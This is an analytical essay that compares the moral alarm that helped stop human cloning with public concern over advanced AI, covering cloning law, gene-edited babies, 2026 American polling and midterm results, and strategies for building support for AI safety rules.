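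The model also underestimated fear of AI judges. People may think a human should decide whether someone goes to prison, however fair the machine is. But the study measured fear, not moral condemnation, so they may just have feared unjust sentences. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) gives the moral explanation some support. Its 302 participants were more willing to let AI check whether others had followed moral rules than to let it make moral decisions (average preference for AI was 46.9 against 34.5). Some said moral decisions need humans because they involve emotion and subjective judgement.

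The fourth concern is control, meaning that humans should be able to overrule a machine and answer for what it does. Of the four, it is closest to the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, though people can want a human to approve a prison sentence without having thought about superhuman machines.

Companies and governments can address some of these concerns by changing how they use AI. For example, a court can use software to search old cases but leave sentencing to a judge. There is no obvious compromise of this kind for human cloning, because most people object to the birth of a cloned child, and closer supervision of clinics would not address their objection.

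Religious objections show a similar difference. The Vatican's newspaper called for a ban on human cloning. *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that the Vatican has warned against putting artifacts in God's place, and that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. Both warnings are about how people use AI, and neither demands a ban.

AI also has no obvious victim comparable to a cloned child. The child would be a person, so people can object to cloning on the child's behalf. Eriksson and colleagues found, however, that people considered it fairly acceptable (5.24 out of 7) for an organisation to shut down an AI that says it is conscious and asks to continue existing.

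### Opposition to dangerous AI

Rejecting AI companions is different from fearing that AI will cause a catastrophe. Marion, the invented hospital accountant, might think it wrong for a lonely widower to marry a chatbot, and no safety test would change her mind. She also wants safety tests on the most powerful systems, and she would worry less if she trusted the results. The moralization study is good evidence about objections like the one to the marriage, but much weaker evidence about fears of catastrophe.

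People can also condemn AI morally because they think it is dangerous. Most people think drunk driving is wrong, but they wouldn't if drink had no effect on driving. Jacob Coxon's accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives" is a moral one of this kind. Someone who agrees with Coxon may be as angry as any opponent of cloning and as willing to campaign, but good evidence that the systems were safe would remove the reason for the anger. So even if most Americans came to call the development of superhuman AI morally wrong, their opposition would not necessarily resemble their opposition to cloning.

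### Asking one sample about cloning, gene editing and AI

The best way to settle the matter would be to ask one random sample of, say, 2,000 adults about cloning a person, editing an embryo to prevent a serious disease, having an AI companion, and building AI more capable than humans at nearly everything. For each, respondents would say whether it is morally wrong, whether governments should ban it whatever the risks and benefits, and whether it would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved. Researchers should randomize the order of the topics, because people who have just condemned cloning may judge AI more strictly.

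Half of the sample, chosen at random, would first read that independent scientists had shown all four to be safe. Suppose reading this reduced the share who call cloning wrong from 86% to 82%, and the share who call building superhuman AI wrong from 50% to 25%. Opposition to AI would then be mostly about danger, even among people who describe it in moral terms. If both shares fell by only a few points, opposition to AI would look much more like opposition to cloning. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points.

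The main difficulty is that many people would not believe the text about superhuman AI, with good reason, since nobody knows how to prove it. Researchers would need to ask respondents whether they believed it and report the results both with and without those who didn't. They would also have to repeat the survey every year or two, because a single survey can show that some people see AI as a moral matter, but not that their number is growing.

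## Whether alarm is what stopped human cloning

People who want to restrict AI often cite human cloning as proof that moral alarm can hold a technology back. Alarm probably did help to stop human cloning. Almost thirty years after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, nobody has reliably reported the birth of a cloned child, and preventing one did not take a worldwide police state. But cloning a person would also be dangerous, difficult and useful to very few people, so it might never have spread even if the public had been indifferent. How much alarm helped matters for AI because AI has far more money and users behind it.

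### What the law did

On 12 January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, 19 European countries signed the first binding international ban on human cloning, as Laurance reported in the *Independent*. Article 1 of the ban, the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead, and Article 2 allows no exceptions.

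The reasons given for the ban were mainly moral. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) bases the ban "first and foremost on human dignity", which cloning would endanger by turning people into instruments. It adds that cloning would be unjustified even if nobody seemed to be using the clone as an instrument. Proof that cloning was safe would not answer this argument. The protocol takes no position on cloning cells for research. The convention to which it belongs also prohibits heritable changes to DNA, including those made by gene editing.

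The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025) lists 24 countries that had ratified the protocol by November 2025. Another nine, including France and Italy, had signed but not ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, though both ban reproductive cloning under their own laws.

Britain's ban began as an emergency measure. The government had relied on its fertility regulator to refuse a licence to anyone who wanted to clone a baby. Then the Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed embryo research, challenged the rules in court. Klotzko writes in *A Cloning Emergency in Britain* that the judge decided the 1990 law on embryos did not cover those made by nuclear transfer, which left the regulator with no power over them. According to the Department of Health's notes on the new law, the ruling came on 15 November 2001 and the ban took effect 19 days later, on 4 December.

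The UK's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". A 2008 Act replaced it with a broader rule that bans both cloned and gene-edited babies. An embryo placed in a woman must now come from fertilisation and have unaltered DNA, with a possible exception to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. British scientists can still get a licence to clone embryos for research.

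The members of the United Nations all opposed the birth of a cloned baby, as Baptist Press reported, but they failed to agree on a treaty because they disagreed about research cloning. Costa Rica, the United States and many other countries wanted to ban that too, while Britain, China, Japan and others did not. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that in November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the debate for two years. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against "all forms of human cloning" by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain was one of many countries that voted against it because it made no exception for research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

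The same disagreement blocked a federal ban in the United States. The New Atlantis' *Part Four*, a chapter of a 2015 report that argues for banning all human cloning, describes the main attempts to pass a ban.

| Year | Proposed federal law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Fine of up to $5,000 for using a human body cell to make a clone | No vote |
| 1998 | Fine of $1 million for placing a cloned embryo in a uterus, with research allowed | No vote |
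| 2001 | Ban on all human cloning, including for research | Passed the House 265–162, no Senate vote |
| 2003 | Ban on all human cloning, including for research | Passed the House 241–155, no Senate vote |
| 2007 | Ban on cloning to produce a child, with research allowed | Lost in the House 204–213 |

About nine in ten Americans opposed cloning a baby when these bills were before Congress, but Congress passed none of them. Most Republicans wanted to protect cloned embryos, while most Democrats wanted to protect research, and each side preferred no ban to the other side's ban.

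State laws banned human cloning in only part of the country. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* lists seven states that banned all human cloning as of 2015 and ten that banned only cloning to produce a child. More than half of the states had no law on cloning. One of these was Oregon, where scientists first obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the position that cloning a person without first applying to it would be unlawful. It stated this in a 1998 letter to the boards that review medical research, adding that it would refuse permission because of unresolved safety questions. No court has tested the claim. In much of the United States, the only legal obstacle to cloning a person has been the FDA's reading of a law that does not mention cloning, so something other than the threat of prison must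 have discouraged American scientists.

American law on heritable gene editing is just as indirect. Since late 2015, Congress has attached a condition, or rider, to the FDA's annual funding that forbids the agency to consider any application for a clinical trial involving an embryo with heritable genetic changes. Running such a trial without the FDA's permission is illegal, so the rider works as a ban. But Congress has to renew the rider with each budget, and could end the ban by leaving it out.

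### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The scientist wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had simpler ways to protect a child from a father's infection, and the editing did not exactly reproduce the natural mutation that makes some people resistant. A third edited child was later born to another couple.

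In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) calls this a failure of governance. Chinese ministry regulations prohibited such experiments, and scientists had publicly asked for a pause in them. Some other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it.

After the experiment, He Jiankui lost his university post, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two of his colleagues. China then changed its criminal law, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo can go to prison for up to seven years.

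The case shows that one determined scientist can ignore condemnation when the technique is easy enough. Editing an embryo takes a fertility clinic, a widely available tool and a willing couple. No further births of this kind have been confirmed, which may be because other scientists feared prison or because they thought the technique unsafe.

Scientists no longer agree on what to do. Vermeer recounts that some responded to the births by calling for a worldwide moratorium, while many other leading scientists thought one unnecessary or unhelpful. Later reports from the World Health Organization and national academies set out conditions for clinical trials and did not strictly recommend a moratorium.

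Several companies have since set out to edit embryos, mostly to prevent inherited disease. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Some of the start-ups have closed, but others are still operating. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company whose founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. The company is testing its technique on cells.

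No comparable company is openly trying to clone people. Public opinion may be one reason, because Americans are divided about editing embryos to prevent disease but almost united against cloning. Another is that a service offering parents healthy children is much easier to sell than one offering copies of existing people.

### Why has nobody cloned a person?

Public condemnation is one explanation for what stopped human cloning. A scientist who cloned a baby could expect to lose funding, colleagues and perhaps a career. President Clinton's ban on federal funding probably added little to this pressure. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* calls the ban largely symbolic, since Congress had already stopped funding research that creates or destroys embryos. But Clinton also asked private companies not to clone humans.

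Scientists' own norms may have mattered more than public opinion, because few other people know how to clone anything. Most scientists say they have no interest in cloning babies, but their objection was more conditional than the public's. One scientific panel proposed an enforceable ban on reproductive cloning, to be reconsidered within five years if compelling new evidence on safety emerged and a national debate supported a review (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The panel wanted cloning for stem cells to remain legal.

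The medical danger of human cloning was real. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts to put a nucleus into an egg. Monkeys are a closer guide to humans, and in research published in 2010, scientists in Oregon transferred 67 cloned monkey embryos without a single birth. In 2018 a team in Shanghai produced two healthy cloned macaques using cells from a fetus. When the same team used cells from adult monkeys, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 females. Twenty-two became pregnant and two gave birth, but both infants soon died. A fertility clinic with similar results would see dozens of miscarriages and infant deaths before it produced a healthy child.

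Some people were apparently willing to try anyway. Clonaid, which belonged to a religious movement that approved of cloning, claimed in 2002 to have cloned a baby but gave no evidence. In 2009 the fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos claimed to have transferred cloned embryos to four women, none of whom had a baby. If these attempts were real, condemnation did not prevent them, and they probably failed because cloning is difficult.

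Demand was also weak. Most people who cannot conceive would rather have a child related to both partners, or use donated eggs or sperm, than raise a clone of one partner. A few grieving parents might want to clone a dead child, but they would be a small market for a clinic that would probably have to break the law.

Governments had little to gain either. A cloned soldier or scientist would take about twenty years to grow up and would not inherit the original's training. In 1963 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did propose cloning people "of attested ability". Three years later the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested that cloning would suit the aims of eugenics better than breeding, but no government is known to have tried cloning people.

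These causes reinforced each other, so it is a mistake to look for a single thing that stopped cloning. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 clinics have the skills to attempt cloning, that condemnation and the law deter 99% of them, and that each of the remaining ten has a one in ten chance of producing a baby. The expected result is one cloned child. If nothing deterred the clinics and they all tried, it would be 100. If 99% were still deterred but every attempt succeeded, it would be ten.

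Condemnation may also have kept cloning dangerous. Scientists make a procedure safer by practising it, and hardly anyone would fund or approve practice on human pregnancies. Alarm could therefore have caused part of what looks like a technical obstacle. It can't be the only reason cloning is still dangerous, because scientists have practised cloning monkeys since the 1990s and still lose nearly all the embryos.

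### Cases that separate the explanations

Other reproductive technologies had some of these obstacles but not all of them. Comparing them gives some idea of which obstacles mattered.

| Technology | American opinion | Other obstacles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a person | About 90% opposed | Very dangerous, few customers | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Divided, depending on the purpose | Uncertain safety, and embryo testing is usually an alternative | Three known children, all in China |
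| IVF | 60% in favour in 1978 | Unknown risks at first, but many customers | Routine |
| Animal cloning | About 60% say it is wrong | Many failures, but some paying customers | Legal and practised |
| Research cloning | Divided, depending on the wording | Too few human eggs, and a rival method | Achieved, then largely overtaken |

Animal cloning is the clearest evidence that disapproval alone doesn't stop a technology. Most Americans disapprove of it, yet companies clone cattle, horses and pets, and a cloned dog costs about $50,000. Customers don't need the majority's approval, and failed attempts harm animals. Someone who thinks alarm stopped human cloning could fairly answer that disapproval of animal cloning is weaker than disapproval of human cloning, and that few people care enough to campaign against it. Disapproval may need to be more intense or closer to unanimous to have much effect.

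IVF shows how much demand matters. The American government declined to fund IVF research, but clinics spread anyway because infertile couples paid for treatment. But most of the public approved of IVF from the start, so its spread doesn't show that public condemnation is powerless.

Research cloning lost ground largely because a better method appeared. Cloning embryos for their stem cells required human eggs, which were scarce, especially where paying women for them was illegal. Then researchers learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. In 2008 even Ian Wilmut, Dolly's creator, announced that he was moving to the new method. It was simpler and avoided the ethical and political difficulties of using eggs and embryos, so moral objections had some influence here too, partly because scientists had an alternative.

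The best test of what alarm can do would be a technology that was safe, useful to many people and condemned by nearly everyone. None of these technologies met all three conditions, and human cloning has never been safe or in demand. Still, the comparison suggests that alarm works best against a technology that few people want or that can be replaced.

### How AI compares

AI differs from human cloning in almost every respect that made restraint easy.

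| | Human cloning | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | No major company or investor | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Users | None | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Rivalry between states | None known | The United States and China compete for economic and military advantage |
| Defining a ban | One sentence about how an embryo was made | A line between dangerous systems and useful ones |
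| Checking for violations | A DNA test can identify a clone | Large data centres are hard to hide, but copied software is not |
| Effect of one violation | Harm to one mother and child | Possibly harm to everyone |

Companies spend more than ten thousand times as much on AI each year as Preventive raised to edit embryos. Nobody's pension depended on human cloning, but investors in AI expect a return, and they and their employees will oppose a law that prevents it.

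States also have reasons to continue developing AI that they never had with cloning. Vermeer notes that AI, unlike gene editing of human embryos, has both civilian and military uses, and that the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI hardware to keep its lead. A government that gives up advanced AI might fear falling behind in weapons, intelligence and trade, whereas one that gives up cloning has little reason to worry if a neighbour carries on.

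A ban on AI would be harder to write. British law could identify a cloned embryo by the simple fact that it did not come from fertilisation. No such fact distinguishes an AI system that could escape human control from one that is merely very good at programming. Lawmakers could limit the computing power used to train a system, but as developers find more efficient methods, they could build systems below the limit that are as capable as earlier ones above it. Lawmakers could instead ban systems with certain abilities, but a developer may discover that a system has those abilities only after building it.

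Inspectors checking compliance could find an AI training site more easily than a secret fertility clinic. Training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Control is harder once a system has been trained, because someone who steals or publishes it can copy it at almost no cost, while each cloned child would need another egg and another nine-month pregnancy.

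Vermeer describes how the American government restricted exports of strong encryption, the technology that scrambles messages, for decades. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and American companies lost business. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any rule that depends mainly on controlling software. By contrast, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons focused on materials, tests and missiles, which inspectors can track.

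The last row of the table may matter most, because a taboo that has been good enough for cloning could fail completely for AI. A ban on cloning would still prevent nearly all the harm if one clinic in a hundred ignored it, but one developer in a hundred ignoring a ban on dangerous AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Could a taboo hold back advanced AI?

The analogy still has some merit, because attitudes among experts can change within a generation and new technologies need experts. Haldane and Lederberg were eminent scientists who publicly discussed copying gifted people, but by the late 1990s hardly any respected scientist would defend cloning a person. If the best AI researchers came to see building superhuman systems as shameful, companies would struggle to build them, whatever their investors wanted.

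Supporters can also point out that nobody depends on superhuman AI yet. A ban on it could leave today's chatbots alone, just as bans on reproductive cloning left IVF alone. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, so a government would have far fewer organisations to watch than it does with fertility clinics. And if a ban drove money and talented people into other work, progress would slow even in countries without a ban.

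Nuclear power may be a better precedent for AI than cloning, because it was a valuable technology with an established industry. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, as public opposition grew and stricter safety rules helped make them too expensive. Ordinary regulation was enough to bring this about, and the rest of the economy kept growing. But France and later China built many reactors, so alarm in one country did not stop the technology elsewhere. Nuclear power also had substitutes in coal and gas, and it isn't obvious what would replace advanced AI.

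The main argument against the analogy is about timing. Vermeer describes the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its harms are hard to foresee then, and by the time they are clear, change is difficult and expensive. People condemned human cloning before anyone could do it, so governments banned it before it had an industry to defend it. Alarm about AI spread after hundreds of millions of people had started using it. Superhuman AI doesn't exist yet, but companies are approaching it by improving products they already sell, so there is no natural place to stop.

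Vermeer also thinks that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks. Biologists had such agreement in the 1970s, when a fairly small group of them paused some genetic engineering experiments over a limited set of safety questions. The 2023 call for a pause in AI did not, and even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer concedes that an incident could change this by making the danger obvious. Since that study appeared in 2024, warnings from inside the AI companies have become much louder and some of their leaders have endorsed slowing down, though doing so is much easier than giving up a profitable technology.

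Part of this history suggests that it helps to be precise about the danger. Every country in the UN talks on cloning opposed cloned babies, but the talks broke down because some governments insisted on banning cloning for research as well. A proposal to ban AI systems that humans can't control could fail in the same way if its supporters also tried to use it to settle arguments about art, jobs or data centres.

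On balance, human cloning is weak evidence that alarm could stop advanced AI. It shows that most of the world can refrain from something for decades without extreme surveillance, but the temptation to clone people was always small. Heritable gene editing may soon provide a better test. If the start-ups make it safe and parents begin to ask for it, governments will have to decide whether to keep banning something people want.

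## What this implies for building support for AI safety measures

Most Americans already think AI needs rules. The harder problems for AI safety campaigners are that hardly anyone bases their vote on the issue, and that many people who want rules are thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or electricity bills rather than systems that could escape human control. The four explanations of public alarm suggest different ways to deal with these problems, and campaigners disagree about which to choose.

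### What Americans want done

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI, not stop it.

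Support for a halt depends on what alternatives people are offered. The share who backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey was about twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, probably partly because Quinnipiac offered a milder option. In the institute's survey, nearly three-quarters favoured slow, heavily regulated development, more than backed a pause. Many people would apparently accept a pause but would prefer something less drastic.

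About as many people support specific AI safety rules as oppose human cloning, but the public wanted cloning banned, whereas it mostly wants conditions placed on AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults. In the survey, 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the power to block a risky system.

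Polls can overstate support for caution when the question mentions no drawback, but support remains high when a question raises the most common objection, that China will pull ahead. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters chose developing AI carefully over developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative in the institute's poll. The institute campaigns for such standards, but its result is consistent with the others.

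### Who people trust to do it

Americans want rules for AI but distrust the companies and government officials who might write them. Three-quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, according to Gallup. Trust in government is not much higher. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63% of voters had no faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

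Neither party has an advantage in public trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

This distrust affects which measures campaigners can win public support for. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought industry-drafted rules were meant mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were meant mainly to protect the public. A company's endorsement may help a bill through Congress but make voters suspicious of it. Endorsements from independent scientists are safer. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked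 above the companies building it.

### The gap between the parties

Tech Brew (2025) reports that in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025 the gap had closed. *What's scaring people about AI?*, an October 2025 study of 403 Americans by Travis M., found that political leaning made no significant difference to overall concern.

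Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans. The table includes an early summer poll by YouGov (2026) and a February and March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which asked workers whether they were worried about losing work to AI.

| Survey, 2026 | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February to March | Worried about losing a job or hours to AI | 50% | 41% | 32% |
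| YouGov, May to June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | – | 54% |
| YouGov, September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% |

The gap on the speed of AI was 5 points in early summer and 22 points in September. Different pollsters asked the question, so the increase is uncertain, but a change in wording is unlikely to explain all of it. President Trump probably contributed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that he has opposed slowing AI down for fear that China will gain an advantage, and many Republicans will have followed his lead.

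Most Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and the parties agree on more than these figures suggest. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans supported each aim, but the parties disagreed about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. A campaign for human control over AI can therefore appeal to both parties, but one that leads with the environment will probably lose Republican support.

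*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) examined survey answers from outside the United States, including opinions on European Union rules, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. One of the strongest predictors of support for new legal requirements was whether people thought existing rules went far enough. Political ideology mattered mainly through that judgement, though people who saw AI chiefly as a risk seemed more influenced by ideology and emotion. If Americans are similar, explaining what current law fails to cover may win more support across parties than trying to frighten people further. But the data come from a survey, not an experiment, and people who already want new laws may be quicker to call the old ones inadequate.

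### How much AI mattered in the 2026 elections

Most voters have an opinion about AI, but very few rank it as their top issue. Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, a survey found that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Yet when a *New York Times*/Siena poll let people name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*).

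The title of *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026), published by the privacy group EPIC, gives a very different impression. This figure and the earlier one could both be accurate, because someone can take AI into account without ranking it first. Marion, the invented hospital accountant, would tell a pollster that AI affects her vote, then choose a candidate because of health costs.

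Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms, but commentators disagree about how AI affected the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

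Hashim's view fits the polls better. When a party wins almost everywhere, nearly everything it campaigned on can look like the reason it won. But some politicians evidently thought the issue would help them. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

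Campaign money may have mattered more than voters' priorities. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while funds that support AI safety did well. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry less as a result. But one lost race is thin evidence of weakness, and safety groups may be taking credit for victories that would have come anyway in the Democratic wave.

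The clearest votes were on data centres. Of 41 local ballot measures, all but one went against them. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city's charter, while those in Perry, Ohio, placed conditions on companies seeking tax breaks. Opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). In an earlier poll, in March, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and opponents' reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%) (Texas Scorecard, *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 2026).

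Many people who vote against data centres might have voted the same way against an aluminium smelter. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of support for AI safety, but could still slow AI down. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Companies could build elsewhere, or pay for their own power stations and water supplies, and much of the local opposition might then disappear.

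Politicians can still pass a law on an issue that is a low priority for voters, because few voters will punish them for it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Hashim predicts a bill in early 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, though the president would have to sign it. In the essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed such rules in the midterms and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. The polls support the claim that voters want rules, but the election results provide little evidence either way. Company lobbyists will also find it easier to weaken the bill if few voters are watching.

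### Making it shameful to build dangerous AI

One strategy is to treat building dangerous AI as a moral offence. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller explained how this might work in an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Miller (2023), in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, predicted that lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would provoke public outrage, and that the outrage would deprive the industry of four things it needs:

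- **Researchers** would leave for respectable work such as cybersecurity or computer games.
- **Investors** would avoid AI companies as many already avoid tobacco and weapons.
- **Suppliers** of chips, cloud computing and legal services would fear being tainted by association.
- **Governments** would find it easier to pass laws and agree on treaties.

Stigma would help to enforce a ban, because friends and colleagues would report people who broke it. Miller thought AI researchers were especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to high status and have little practice at being disliked. He cites human cloning, which stigma made fairly easy for governments to ban. He takes no position on whether a backlash against AI would be good, but others have since argued for one.

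This strategy relies on the moral explanation of alarm. If it worked, a company's reassuring test results would do little to undo the alarm. It could also work without a majority, as long as the alarm took hold among AI researchers.

But many Americans do not see creating AI as wrong in itself. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46% rejected the idea that humanity should not have the power to create AI, and 36% thought it would be irresponsible not to create it, given the potential benefits. Outrage over sexual chatbots and layoffs could also be directed at the wrong systems. These problems involve AI that people already use, so a campaign that exploits them might discredit medical software while a laboratory quietly builds something far more dangerous.

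Shame would not affect all researchers equally. Miller observes that scientists in other stigmatised fields tend to be unusually disagreeable and thick-skinned, because the others left or never joined. In AI, shame might drive out the most conscientious researchers first and leave the most reckless. That would matter less if so many left that the work stopped.

Stigma could also become partisan. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a discussion of a Twitter poll by Miller, includes the suggestion that left-wing populists might oppose AI because of unemployment and inequality, and religious conservatives because simulated souls disgust them. Both sides would then have a reason to condemn it, but if one party came to regard AI developers as villains, the other might defend them. Stigma could also lead to violence. One comment beneath Miller's 2023 essay calls for "just the right amount" of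 stigma, enough to pause AI for decades but not enough to get anyone hurt, though nobody knows how to control public anger that precisely.

A narrower taboo, only against building systems that nobody can reliably control, would avoid some of these problems. Like the taboo on drunk driving, it would depend on people believing that the danger is real, so campaigners would still have to persuade them with evidence.

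### Arguing from risk and evidence

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a former British minister, makes that case without trying to shame anyone. He supports prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He cites warnings from the head of the British security service MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the chief executive of Anthropic. He also notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt wants targeted rules for the most powerful models, so that useful applications can flourish.

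This strategy treats alarm as a judgement about danger, as the dread explanation does. The measures it proposes are close to what the public already wants, and it avoids antagonizing people who like their chatbot. Americans also seem to prefer this kind of argument. In the Wisconsin survey, respondents thought 57% of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42% on the public's values.

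Hunt's precedents are of mixed relevance to AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, shows that rivals can agree to give up a dangerous technology, but no industry as valuable as AI depended on chemical weapons. Hunt also presents Britain's IVF standards in the 1990s as an example of regulating a technology before it had fully arrived, but IVF had already been in use for more than a decade. The standards are a good example of supervising a technology that people already wanted, which may be closer to what a government could do with AI.

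People may also tire of warnings. A campaign that predicts catastrophe loses credibility with each year that passes without one, even if the danger is growing. Belief in the danger also doesn't necessarily make people act on it, since few of the voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely named AI as a top issue. Repeating that AI could kill everyone may therefore win little more support unless campaigners also give people something specific to demand.

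### Starting with present harms

Many critics want to talk about the harm AI does now. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates risk. A House of Lords committee similarly called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, although it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the committee's position, also objects on behalf of poorer countries that wealthy people who worry about future suffering may overlook those whom digital technology is already harming.

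Present harms are easier to imagine than a superhuman machine. When Travis M. asked people about 16 possible problems, they worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth and handing increasing control to AI came seventh, though most of the lower-ranked worries were too close together for their order to mean much. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota who could picture "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate, taking jobs like his.

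Drawing attention to harms people can already see should make them more worried about AI, if everyday experience of its benefits is what keeps them calm. People can understand a scam call that imitates a daughter's voice without knowing any theory of superintelligence. New cases also keep appearing, so the warnings don't lose their effect.

The main problem is that fixing these harms may not reduce the larger danger. A company could label its fake videos, compensate artists and retrain truck drivers, then build a system it can't control. Voters might reasonably conclude that the government had dealt with AI. But some measures address both kinds of harm. Strict liability, which Hashim thinks Congress might consider, would make developers pay for damage even if they had not been careless. It would give them a reason to prevent scams as well as more serious accidents, though no company could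 pay for a catastrophe.

### Uniting people with different worries

Campaigners could also try to bring the worried groups together. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, credits the results of November's ballot measures to people united against data centres, AI and wealthy technology executives, and thinks this is only a beginning. A commenter on Miller's essay similarly tells people in AI safety that they "are not the one community concerned".

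A broad alliance makes sense if social amplification drives alarm. People who ignore a warning from a computer scientist may listen when they also hear it from a trade union, a church and a parents' group. An alliance would also help counter the low priority given to AI, since politicians find it harder to ignore a demand that several organised groups share.

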